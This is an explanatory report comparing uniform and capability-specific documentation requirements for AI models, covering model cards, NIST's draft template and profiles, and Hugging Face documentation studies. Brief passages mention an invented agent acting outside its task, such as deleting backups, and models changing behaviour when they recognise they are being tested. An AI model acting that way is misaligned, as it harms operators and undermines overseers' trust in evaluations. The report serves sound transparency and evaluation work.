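# Standardised and Capability-Specific Documentation Requirements for AI Models

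## What AI model documentation is for, and two ways to require it

AI model documentation is what a developer publishes about a model's purpose, how it was trained and tested, and what may go wrong with it. The best-known form is the model card, a short structured document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Developers of the most capable models also publish system cards, longer reports on a released model or product that usually cover safety tests and safeguards. Companies use these names loosely. "Model report" is a more general term for any published document that reports a model's safety tests.

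Standards bodies and lawmakers now set out what such documents should contain, and they can choose between two basic designs. A uniform template uses the same documentation fields for every model or component, whatever its capabilities. A capability-specific requirement covers one kind of capability, such as cyber attack or biology, with questions written for it. Which design serves safety better depends partly on who reads the documents.

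### The readers and their decisions

A company that builds a product on another firm's model has to decide whether the model suits the job and what to build around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, compares a model to an engine that needs a car built around it. If the documentation shows that the model has poor accuracy on some topic, the company can add a filter or have a person check the output before anyone acts on it.

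Online platforms that search for images of child sexual abuse face a decision of this kind. They have relied on a handful of classifiers (models that sort images into categories) whose makers published almost nothing about how well they work. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new classifier with a model card that gives evaluation details. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the card gives platforms, for the first time, the information they need to use such a system well. Mitchell co-wrote the paper, so the praise comes partly from someone with a stake in the format. A short card is also easier to write for this classifier because it performs only one task. A general-purpose model can write software, advise on laboratory work and operate a web browser, so readers of its documentation want to know very different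 things.

Governments have to decide whether and how early to intervene. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough documentation protects against both too much and too little caution, and gives outsiders time to prepare before a capability arrives. This timing matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because developers often cannot withdraw them after release.

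Outside evaluators, such as government institutes and independent researchers, need the details of a developer's test method to decide whether to believe the result and what to test next. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on a published set of questions about laboratory protocols, it replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended answers to make the test harder. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but point out that outsiders cannot understand it unless the developer documents it.

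The general public has the least specific decision to make, roughly how much to trust a company's claims, and the least time to make it. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found about 476,000 words in 22 model and system cards and their supporting material. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which would take about two hours to read at 250 words a minute.

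### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of items and a score.

A test score matters for safety only if the test is relevant to some real harm. A threat model makes that link by describing who could cause which harm, how, and where the AI model would help. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science education tries to make a dangerous pathogen. If, as the example assumes, laboratory technique is a major barrier for people like these, a model that gives PhD-level advice on technique would be a concern, and a test of laboratory troubleshooting would be worth running.

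Elicitation means the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. A baseline is the human or earlier-model result that a reader compares the model's score with.

Developers use evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a law or the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. One test is seldom enough to decide this, but a developer can specify in advance a low score that would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

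An information hazard is a detail that could help someone cause harm if the developer published it, such as a test question that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The developer can withhold the question from the public and show it to an independent body, which then provides a third-party attestation, a statement that it has seen the withheld material.

### Two ends of a range

Pure examples of either design are uncommon, and a single document can combine them. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), keeps one set of headings for all models but allows anyone to write a profile, which is a set of additions that adapts the template to one domain or risk level. A biology profile could require entries for the human baseline and the elicitation under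 the heading "Evaluation". It could also make an optional heading required, but it could not contradict the template.

So a requirement can have uniform headings with specific questions under them. Model cards have moved in the same direction. *PASTA* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems against several policies at once, makes the common comparison of model cards to nutrition labels, then lists versions that later researchers adapted for particular purposes, including one based on the EU's AI Act. The EU uses both designs, with a common form for models and a separate report on systemic risks.

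### An invented model

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. A model scores 60% on a biology test and completes 3 of 10 simulated attacks on computer networks. Testers also run it 50 times as an AI agent, meaning that it is connected to tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human involvement. In 2 of those runs, it acts outside its task.

In the basic NIST template, all of this belongs in one optional field named "Evaluation", which Amironesei and Dunietz define as "evidence regarding the model's quality and fitness for use". A developer could fill it in as follows:

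> Biology test: 60%. Simulated network attacks: 3 of 10 completed. Agent runs with actions outside the task: 2 of 50.

The entry is accurate and is where a reader would look for it. It would also satisfy the basic template, though the draft's fuller default profile recommends more detail.

A biologist would first want to know what kind of people also score 60%. In one of the made-up passages that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate good reporting, 60% is the average for science and engineering undergraduates. The fictional developer registered in advance that any lower score would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill, while 60% or more would call for further testing. The invented model would score exactly at that threshold. In another passage, human experts average 62%. A score of 60% could therefore mean undergraduate level on an easy test and nearly expert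 level on a hard one.

Scores also depend on how hard the testers tried. A fictional model in the same set of illustrations scores 47.3% under standard conditions. With additional scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it to plan and use tools, it scores 52.6%. With the scaffolding, a larger computing budget and the best of five attempts, it scores 63.7%. Under the 60% line, the same model would be cleared on its standard result but sent for more tests on the 63.7%.

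Ten network attacks are a small sample. If they are a random draw from a larger pool of similar attacks, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (the exact 95% confidence interval). A security specialist would also ask which three attacks worked, how many attempts the model had at each, what tools the testers supplied and whether anyone was defending the simulated network. Three successes against undefended practice machines would be poor evidence that the model could break into a defended company network.

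The agent result has a similar interval, from about 0.5% to 14%, but the rate may matter less than what the agent did. Opening an unneeded file and deleting a company's backups are both actions outside the agent's task. A specialist would want a description of both incidents, the permissions the agent held, and the rule the testers used to decide what counted. McCaslin and colleagues call for some of this in any agent test: the criteria for success, the scaffolding, the tools and the environment in which the agent ran. Campsie and colleagues note that models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. If that happened here, 2 in 50 might understate the rate in ordinary use.

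Very few of these questions carry over from one result to the next. For example, asking how human experts compare makes sense for a biology exam score, but much less sense for a count of how often a model deletes the wrong backups.

### The case for each design

One argument for a uniform template is that it would help readers who need information about more than one model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined published model documentation and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and information about evaluation under 52. A person who wants the same fact about ten models has to search each model's documentation separately, and an automated search will miss much of the information. The paper proposes 20 to 30 essential fields for every high-impact model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that without a standard structure, organisations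 will be confused when they compare AI products against their own needs and tolerance for risk.

Industry support for standard documentation is strong. Amironesei and Dunietz report that many stakeholders, most notably companies, expect it to reduce the time, effort and expertise needed to write and read documentation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, commenting on an earlier outline of the NIST template, praised it for supplying relevant information while keeping the format flexible enough to work across sectors. These expectations come from the firms that would have to fill in the forms, and nobody has yet measured the saving. Whether or not it saves effort, a common template applies from the first day to a model whose dangers nobody has foreseen, whereas someone has to identify a dangerous capability before writing questions about it.

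The weakness of standardised documentation is that developers can report results under the same heading but measure them differently. Campsie and colleagues found that two developers reporting the same benchmark may differ in the subset of tasks, the scaffolding or the amount of reasoning effort they use. Putting both scores in a field with the same name would not make them easier to compare.

The argument for capability-specific requirements starts there. As the invented model illustrates, a bare score can support opposite conclusions depending on the baseline and the elicitation, and only someone who knows the field can list the details that decide between them. General questions also let developers give answers that tell the reader nothing. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately removed prompts such as whether a report describes how a test was developed for this reason. They ask instead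 what expertise the question writers had and whether anyone independent reviewed the answer key. For judging one serious danger in one model, a few such answers are more useful than a complete set of general fields.

Documentation requirements don't ensure good testing. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report could meet their standard while describing a badly flawed evaluation, as long as it gave reviewers enough information to notice the flaws. A requirement that applies only to models with a certain capability also depends on somebody checking for that capability, and a developer that never runs a biology test may never find out that the biology questions apply to it. Campsie and colleagues criticise at length tests that only one laboratory uses, but they concede that such a test is not necessarily bad, since developers often write new evaluations because the old ones no longer capture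 the risks they care about. A fixed documentation form can become outdated in the same way.

### Five questions for every case

These arguments turn on a few practical matters, which can be put as questions to any template, standard or law.

1. Can two models be compared? The test has to be the same, and so do the conditions, or the document has to describe the differences well enough for a reader to allow for them.

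2. Does an omission show? A blank field is visible, but only if the field exists. If the invented developer left the network attacks out of its single "Evaluation" entry, the field would still look complete. The point matters because developers tend to leave out the same things. *AI Transparency Atlas* found the largest gaps in safety-critical fields such as cyber risk and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) likewise concludes that documentation gives too much space to performance and too little to risk.

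3. Can a reader judge the risk from what the developer reports? This takes a threat model, a baseline and an account of the elicitation, along with some statement of what the developer concluded from the result.

4. What does the document cost to produce? Amironesei and Dunietz expect the cost to rise with the extent of the documentation, although careful records can save work later. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* describes system cards as costly to maintain and a poor fit for small models. McCaslin and colleagues reply, for their own standard, that a developer which has run a rigorous test already holds the answers, and can give many of them in a few sentences. That is plausible for a large laboratory. It is less so for a small firm that has never run such a test.

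5. Does it reveal anything dangerous or proprietary? The same evaluation result can help a customer choose a model and help an attacker choose a target. Amironesei and Dunietz advise developers to leave private and proprietary information out of public documents, and expect regulators and business customers to receive fuller versions. Third-party attestation is another way to handle the problem, though the public then has to trust the body that saw the missing pages.

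## Model cards: one voluntary template for every model

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so most people date the model card to that year.

Model cards were a response to errors that became known only after AI systems were in use and the people affected had complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have learned this from the documentation, which contained very little about performance.

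The template has nine sections:

| Section | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, the licence, a contact address |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and surroundings that may change performance |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, the decision thresholds and the uncertainty |
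| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them and how the developer prepared them |
| Training data | The same for the training data where possible, and otherwise some basic facts |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on human life, mitigations, risks and harms, fraught uses |
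| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data |

The most important sections of the card are those from Factors to Quantitative analyses. In one of the paper's two worked examples, a model classifies celebrities in photographs as smiling or not smiling, and the card breaks down its errors by age and gender. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for any other group. It also missed more real smiles among men overall than among women. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model would be better suited to picking out fun moments from a photo collection than to detecting when someone isn't smiling.

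The other example is a classifier that estimates how toxic an online comment will seem to readers. Its card compares two versions on the same artificial test sentences. The first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later version performed more evenly. A uniform format works well here because the reader is comparing two models on one test, using one measure.

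### Why dangerous capabilities have no field

Both models perform a single task, and a tester can mark each answer right or wrong. The intended use therefore determines the tests in a model card. Mitchell and colleagues advise developers to choose metrics that fit the model's structure and purpose, and test data that represent its typical uses and include some harder cases.

A dangerous-capability test starts from a use that the developer doesn't intend, such as breaking into a company's network. A high score is bad, and to interpret it readers need a threat model, a baseline and an account of how testers elicited the capability. Readers didn't need these for a smile detector, which has no hidden skills that a better prompt could reveal.

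The template's nearest equivalent is a pair of prompts under Ethical considerations. Under "Risks and harms", the developer describes who is likely to be harmed, how likely the harm is and how large it would be, or notes that it considered these and could not determine them. Under the other prompt, the developer lists "especially fraught" uses. A developer can answer both in a sentence without running any tests. The paper's summary of the template lists nine prompts under Model details and none under Ethical considerations. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) proposes recasting the Ethical considerations section in terms of trustworthiness and risk management.

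Mitchell and colleagues did not intend the nine sections to be complete and invited developers to adapt them, which some have done. *AI Transparency Atlas* describes biological risk assessments and cybersecurity stress tests in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, and cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) in Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But each laboratory chose its own headings and tests, so these additions lack the template's main advantage of a common format.

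### What developers fill in

Most evidence about ordinary practice comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A card there is a text file with a short machine-readable header. The site offers a writing tool, a guidebook and templates but does not require a card, as *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) notes.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024), the best-known count of model cards, examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. About 43% of them (32,111) had a card. A keyword search for the usual sections found one on training in 74.3% of cards, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the figures were 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation. Over time, training sections became more common, while sections on limitations and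 evaluation became rarer.

Even the evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set. Developers had largely dropped the breakdown of results by group, which was the main purpose of the original proposal.

Three years later, *AI Transparency Atlas* checked 100 Hugging Face cards for 11 categories of information and graded each category as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. Architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements each appeared in over 90% of cards. Safety evaluation appeared in about 65%, bias and out-of-scope uses in about 60%, and interpretability (how far people can understand the model's workings) in about 20%. The paper says safety-critical categories often fall below 50%, but in its own figures only interpretability does. A bigger problem is that many cards mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations, but few covered them in detail.

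The figures of 17% in 2022 and 65% in 2025 are not evidence of progress, because the two studies counted different things and the later one used a small sample chosen for variety. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (July 2026) covered far more models, and its results are closer to the 2022 figure. It extracted information automatically for about 98,000 models and found technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. These figures may be too low, since the same process found no statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe.

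### Safety words in popular open-weight models

In their August 2026 position paper, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card. The researchers searched the cards for words linked to 12 categories of risk. The largest categories were information security (288 models), chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities (256), and harmful bias (183).

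The method doesn't show that half of the most popular open-weight models have documentation on weapons of mass destruction. A card counted towards a category if it contained at least one word from that category's list, and the lists include very general words. "Capabilities" is on the lists for both information security and CBRN, so a card that advertises "multilingual capabilities" would count towards both. "Availability" also counts as information security, and "danger" as CBRN. The totals are therefore upper limits on how many cards discuss these subjects, and are almost no guide to how many developers ran a test. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of general warnings, for instance that a model may produce harmful content, with no test method or observed failures.

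Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of the safety keywords a model card contained. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google were dense with safety words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. When the researchers mapped the cards by text similarity, several developers' cards formed separate clusters. The researchers conclude that safety content follows the developer more closely than popularity or technical characteristics, though the regression they report covers only popularity.

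Part of this pattern may come from copying. Qwen models account for 96 of the 500 cards (19.2%), and if their developer reuses text between releases, it has made far fewer than 96 decisions about what to disclose. Long cards are also more likely to contain any given keyword. The 500 cards are therefore weaker evidence than 500 independent choices would be, though neither point undermines the conclusion that house style matters.

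This result does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Liang and colleagues that the most downloaded models had fuller cards. Liang and colleagues compared the top 100 models with everything on the site, including thousands of hobby projects, while Chae and colleagues looked for differences within a group that was already popular. Popular models can have better cards than obscure ones even if the most popular model's card is no better than the five-hundredth's.

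### Missing fields, no enforcement or no motive

Model cards may contain little safety information because the template lacks the right fields, because nobody enforces it, or because developers have no reason to fill it in. Adding fields would fix only the first problem.

The best evidence on missing fields comes from *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, July 2025), which compares model cards with ethics guidelines. It compiles 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks (including the original model card), three earlier studies of cards and ten actual cards, and records which sources cover each requirement. Five of the cards came from a list that the earlier studies had praised, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

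By their coding, the original template covers 20 of the 43 requirements. For example, it has no field for explaining how a person can override the model's predictions. When a field is missing, a reader can't tell whether the developer had nothing to report or never considered the question.

Together, the five praised cards cover only 13 requirements, two of which (instructions for using the model and its benefits to society) are not in the template. At least nine of the template's 20 requirements therefore appear in none of the five cards. The trending cards together cover 11 requirements. Ten cards make a very small sample, but rates for limitations and evaluation were also low among 32,111 cards. Developers had standard headings for both and mostly left them out, so adding more fields would probably result in more empty fields.

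Developers also add information that isn't part of the template. Seven of the ten cards explain how to use the model, often with sample code. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers treat the card as a marketing tool, and these additions are consistent with that.

The lack of enforcement is much harder to separate from the lack of motive, because Hugging Face left the choice to the developer in all of these studies, so there are no compulsory cards to compare with. Comparing companies helps a little. Meta, Google and Alibaba all publish on the site under the same lack of rules, which therefore can't explain why their cards differ, although it may well keep the general standard low. New laws could eventually supply a comparison. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), an early look at the EU law's effect on Hugging Face, reports no known earlier broad study of how the site's users act on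 the law.

Liang and colleagues came closest to testing motive directly. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation and uploaded the cards in two batches. They then compared downloads over the three weeks before and after each upload, using 92 similar models as a comparison group. Average weekly downloads rose by 29.0% in the batch of 16 models (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in that batch.

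So a card may bring in users, but the evidence is mixed. The experiment also can't show whether the safety sections contributed, because each model received a whole card at once. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that the documentation features most relevant to popularity were those that help people understand, try, trace and cite a model. Of the 18 popular cards it examined by hand, 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse, but without a matching sample of unpopular cards, this doesn't show that such sections attract users. In interviews summarised by *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

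The effort a section takes also affects whether developers fill it in. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section in the 2022 data, 542 had text that model-building software had apparently generated. Most of the developers who reported emissions did so because a tool did it for them. Automatic reporting won't help document dangerous capabilities until somebody has tested for them.

Missing fields, then, can't be the whole explanation. The existing data aren't enough to decide between the other two, but a trial could provide the evidence. Chae and colleagues suggest rewards such as verification badges and greater visibility for well-documented models. If Hugging Face offered badges to a random group of new models and made a limitations section compulsory for another, the results would show whether developers respond more to a reward or to a rule.

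### The case for the template

Adoption is the model card's clearest success. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found cards for 67% of them, compared with 43% in 2022. Half of these cards were no longer than about 238 words. Even so, no other safety document covers nearly as many models, and users have an obvious first place to look for information about a model.

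Cards are also quick to write. The 42 in the experiment ran to about 600 words and took an average of 40 minutes each, which even a student or a three-person company can manage. That time covers writing up what is already known and does not include any new tests.

Making model cards easier to search is a weaker reason for uniform headings if software can find information under any heading. The header of a Hugging Face card works well for simple facts, and 85% of the 500 popular models stated a licence. The text below the header is harder to search, because *AI Transparency Atlas* counted 947 different section names. But the paper also describes software that searched all the public documentation for 50 models and had three language models vote on whether each topic was detailed, mentioned or absent. The whole exercise cost less than $3.

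A fixed list of topics still matters because it makes omissions visible. Deception, hallucinations and child safety were each worth four points per model, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each topic. They lost 148 on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Calculating these losses required first deciding that every model should have an entry for each topic.

A uniform field is most useful for safety when it applies to every model, as a field for ancestry does. Many developers start from another company's model or train on its output, and the new model may inherit the earlier one's abilities and weaknesses. The replacement "safety card" that Chae and colleagues propose therefore puts more weight on a model's origins than on its capabilities. A user who knows which earlier models shaped a new one can look for tests of those earlier models.

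The rest of their template shows how hard it is to go further with one form. It has entries for jailbreaks, medical advice, self-harm and child safety, most of which record whether the model refuses or handles a request properly. It also includes a warning that users can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. The model's capabilities are then what matters, but the form has no dedicated entry for biological or cyber capability tests. NIST's draft template leaves room for such entries in its profiles.

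## NIST's draft standard: a common template with profiles for special cases

Nobody controls the model card format, and developers change its headings as they like. With its draft NIST AI 300-1, NIST is trying to create a formal standard for public documentation of models and datasets. The draft has one template of eight broad fields for every model, and profiles that can add detailed fields for particular cases. Almost all of its value for safety would have to come from the profiles, because the template only requires a developer to identify the model.

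The draft comes from a pilot project called Zero Drafts, which NIST announced in March 2025. A zero draft is a detailed proposal for a standard, written before a standards body starts its own work. NIST started the project because people repeatedly told it that AI standards were needed quickly and should involve a wider range of experts. It chose two topics, documentation and testing. In September 2025 it published the *Extended Outline* (2025) for the documentation standard and took comments until 17 October. The full draft followed in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September, and NIST describes the next revision as "possibly final".

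NIST then plans to submit the document to INCITS/AI, the industry-led committee that represents the United States in the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Both the committee and the subcommittee would have to accept the proposal, and their members could rewrite it. Amironesei and Dunietz expect NIST to be "just one voice among many" by then. Any resulting standard would be voluntary. The word "shall" in the draft marks requirements that a company must meet only if it claims to conform.

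### Eight fields, one of them required

The table shows the status of each of the eight main fields for models in the base template and in the default profile. The default profile is a fuller version of the template, given in the draft's annex.

| Field | What the developer can report | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying Descriptors | Name, version and origin | Required | Required |
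| Intended Use | Tasks and settings the model suits or doesn't suit | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage Rights and Restrictions | Licence and other terms | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model on set terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Architecture, inputs and outputs | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Data, methods and objectives | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Test methods, results and risk analyses | Optional | Recommended |
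| Maintenance and Monitoring | Updates, incidents and retirement | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Policies and practices the developer followed | Recommended | Recommended |

A developer could conform to the base template with a single entry:

> Identifying Descriptors: Example-1, version 1.0, released by Example Ltd on 1 June 2026.

The invented developer from the first section could therefore leave out its biology test, its network attacks and its agent runs, and still truthfully claim to conform. The base template recommends that developers describe their organisation's practices, but not that they report any test results.

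Amironesei and Dunietz explain that they kept the base template this loose because it has to work for every kind of organisation and model, from large language models to simple predictive ones. That is a good reason not to require particular tests, but a weaker one for making the whole Evaluation field optional, since a developer that has tested nothing could write "none" and readers would still learn something useful.

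Two other rules help the reader more. If a document contains information that belongs in one of the fields, it must include that field, and the field must contain the information or point to it. Fields must also exclude irrelevant material. A developer that mentions a test score in its introduction must therefore include an Evaluation field, and can't fill it with advertising. If a conforming document has no Evaluation field, the reader knows that it reports no evaluations, though not whether the developer ran any. With ordinary model cards, the reader would have to search under dozens of possible headings to learn this.

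The outline recommended that developers fill in every field, whereas the July draft requires one, recommends one and leaves six optional. The outline's description of the evaluation field also included "analyses of risks and impacts". The draft's description mentions only quality and fitness for use, and risk analysis is now optional in that field.

### What the default profile adds

The default profile divides the eight fields into dozens of smaller ones. Under Evaluation, it recommends that developers describe their methods, identify the test datasets and give results. Optional entries cover tests by outside parties (and how much access they had), the model's robustness and the reliability of the results. A developer that completed all of these entries would produce a far better document than most model cards.

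A developer that claims to conform must name either the base template or a specific profile, so it can avoid the profiles by choosing the base. Even if it chooses the default profile, it can skip every recommended field and still claim to conform. If a company offers a model on set terms, has no plans to retire it and doesn't require users to credit anyone, its shortest conforming document needs only the model's name, a brief description, the licence and a version number for the document itself, with no test results.

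The profile has one entry specifically for risk. It recommends an analysis of risks and impacts if people have already publicly documented harm from "this model or similar models". The recommendation might therefore not apply to the first model with a new dangerous ability, because nobody would yet have documented any harm. The entry names only one specific danger, the generation of illegal material such as images of child sexual abuse. Developers of generative AI should cover this danger if they fill in the entry.

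The draft treats datasets more strictly than models. If people have traced harm to a dataset or to similar ones, the default profile for datasets requires the risk analysis. If the dataset has a defined purpose, the profile also requires an account of how the developer checked that the data suit it. Amironesei and Dunietz don't explain why models should face weaker rules than the data used to build them.

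NIST does not require anyone to fill in the recommended fields, but other organisations could. The draft notes that a conformity assessment scheme, in which an assessor checks documents against a standard, can make recommended fields mandatory. A hospital or government department could do much the same in its purchasing contracts, and a shared list of fields would save each buyer from writing its own.

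### Only the architecture and the parameters

The draft defines a model as its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set during training. This leaves out guardrail classifiers, which are separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs and block harmful material. It also leaves out the tools, permissions and other software around the model.

Suppose a model complies with 40 of 100 harmful test requests, and a classifier then blocks 35 of the 40 harmful answers. The failure rate is 40% for the model alone but 5% for the finished product. A competitor that reached 5% by training its model to refuse could document the full improvement, because the default profile has a place for refusal training. The first company's documentation would make its product look much more dangerous than it is.

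The narrow scope works better for an open-weight model. People who download the model may receive no classifier, or may remove the one they receive, so they need the 40% figure.

Amironesei and Dunietz give two reasons for the limit. They find too little published work on documenting whole systems to support a standard, and they see no principled way to include some components and exclude others. They invite reviewers to suggest how to expand the scope without covering entire systems.

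The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, had objected to the same limit in the outline. According to *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, CDT argued that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact. It also disputed the claim about research, saying it had found multiple frameworks for documenting systems. For the time being, CDT asked only that NIST acknowledge the importance of system documentation and commit to covering it later. The July draft leaves the subject to "future work", much as the outline did.

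CDT is right about the need, and large developers already publish system cards to learn from. But the existing frameworks don't necessarily agree, and it is hard for NIST to decide where to draw the line. One workable answer would be to document whatever configuration the developer tested. If a classifier was running during a test, the reader needs to know that to interpret the score.

Under the current draft, a developer could write a second document for the classifier, which is also a model, or add its own main field to the first document. Neither option would necessarily show how well the two models work together, and other developers might describe the same arrangement under different headings.

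CDT also wanted developers to distinguish the datasets used at different stages. The default profile now has an entry for the stage of training at which each dataset was used, though nothing shows that CDT's comment caused the change. CDT also wanted developers to disclose any overlap between training and test data, which can inflate a score because the model may have seen the answers, but the default profile has no entry for this.

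### How a profile works

The writer of a profile might be a company, a trade association, a regulator or a university department. Besides a domain or a risk level, a profile can cover a type of model or a region with its own policies. The draft's rules allow the writer to do the following:

1. Keep the base template intact. The profile can't remove one of the eight fields, change its meaning or contradict its rules.

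2. Raise the status of a main field, from optional to recommended or required, or from recommended to required. The change can apply to all models or only under stated conditions. The writer can't lower a field's status.

3. Add fields, either as new main fields or as subfields within the existing ones. Subfields can have subfields of their own.

4. Set the status of each new field, again with conditions if needed. Any field without a stated status is optional unless another rule says otherwise.

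5. Add instructions on how to fill in a field, including what a developer must leave out.

If a profile requires a field, such as Evaluation, a developer has to put something in it but doesn't have to fill in any particular subfield. To make a subfield compulsory, the profile's writer must say so explicitly. The writer must also either require the field above it in at least the same circumstances, or require the subfield only when the developer has chosen to fill in the field above it.

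To conform to a profile, a document must also conform to the base template. Readers who know the template can therefore navigate a document written for a specialist profile they have never seen.

### An illustrative cyber profile

NIST's draft has no cyber profile, so the one below is invented to show what the rules permit. The last column applies it to the invented model that completed 3 of 10 simulated network attacks. The other details in that column are also invented.

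| Field | Status in the illustrative profile | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (main field) | Raised from optional to required if the model can write software | Contains the entries below |
| Cyber tests run | Required if the model can write software. The developer may answer "none" but must give a reason | 10 simulated network attacks, 3 completed |
| Test conditions | Required if the developer ran a test | Five attempts at each attack, standard security tools, nobody defending the network |
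| Comparison | Recommended | The previous model completed 1 of the same 10 |
| Developer's conclusion | Required if the developer ran a test | The model may help attackers against undefended networks. The test gives no evidence about defended ones |
| Withheld details | Required if the developer withheld anything. Working attack code must stay out of the document | Attack scripts withheld from the public and shown to a government testing institute |

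The last four entries are subfields of "Cyber tests run" and apply only when the developer has filled in that field, which satisfies the rule about subfields. The requirement to leave out attack code is also allowed, because a profile can specify information developers must omit.

The profile applies to any model that can write software, whatever its cyber score, so a developer that ran no cyber test would have to disclose that.

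Under the base template, a developer could have reported only "3 of 10 completed". With the profile, a reader also learns how many attempts the model had at each attack, that nobody was defending the network, and that the score rose from 1 to 3. The rise is weak evidence of progress, because a difference of two attacks out of ten could easily be due to chance. A serious cyber profile would need more than these six entries, but even a short one prevents a developer from reporting a score without context.

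The same rules also limit what profiles can achieve. The draft doesn't set up a body to approve profiles, so a trade association could publish a second cyber profile that only requires developers to state whether they "considered cyber risk". Both profiles would be valid, and developers could choose the easier one. A reader could see which profile a developer claims to have followed, but would have to know how the two differ.

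The invented model would also need a biology profile and an agent profile. Each must agree with the base template, but no rule requires them to agree with each other. One could require a detail that another requires developers to omit. If each defined "attempt" differently, the document would be harder to read than one written under a single specialist standard.

A profile could make models easier to compare by naming a test that every developer must run, but the test would have to be replaced when models outgrow it. NIST is covering evaluation methods in other documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on one of these, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. A cyber profile could refer to such guidance instead of defining evaluation methods from scratch.

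### What to publish and who decides

Amironesei and Dunietz want documentation to be informative, meaning as detailed as its readers need, but they describe several ways detail conflicts with other aims.

The first conflict is with what the draft calls judiciousness, which means publishing only what is useful to the public and appropriate to disclose. In the draft's example, a full description of the training data could help a customer judge a model that processes personal information, but it might expose the people in the data.

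Detail can also make a document harder to understand, particularly for the general public. The draft suggests either separate versions for different readers, which mean more work for the developer, or a layered format in which readers open the details only if they want them.

The third conflict is with keeping the document current, because the more a developer writes, the more it has to revise whenever the model changes. The draft recommends stating when a document was last updated if it contains post-release information, such as monitoring results. Without that date, a reader can't tell whether a lack of reported incidents covers two years or two weeks.

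The draft leaves each organisation to settle these conflicts according to its own objectives. That is sensible for a hobbyist's image classifier, but a company whose model has dangerous capabilities would be deciding whether a bad result is "useful to the public" when publishing it would lose the company sales. A profile could limit this discretion by requiring developers to report certain results, or at least to say when they have withheld something.

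Industry groups that commented on the outline wanted more discretion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked NIST to use less prescriptive language and remove three items that the Chamber considered sensitive or ambiguous: the types of algorithm, the number of parameters and the hyperparameters (the settings chosen for training) (Richards, 2025). The Chamber also warned that detailed documentation of training data could breach licences and expose companies to lawsuits.

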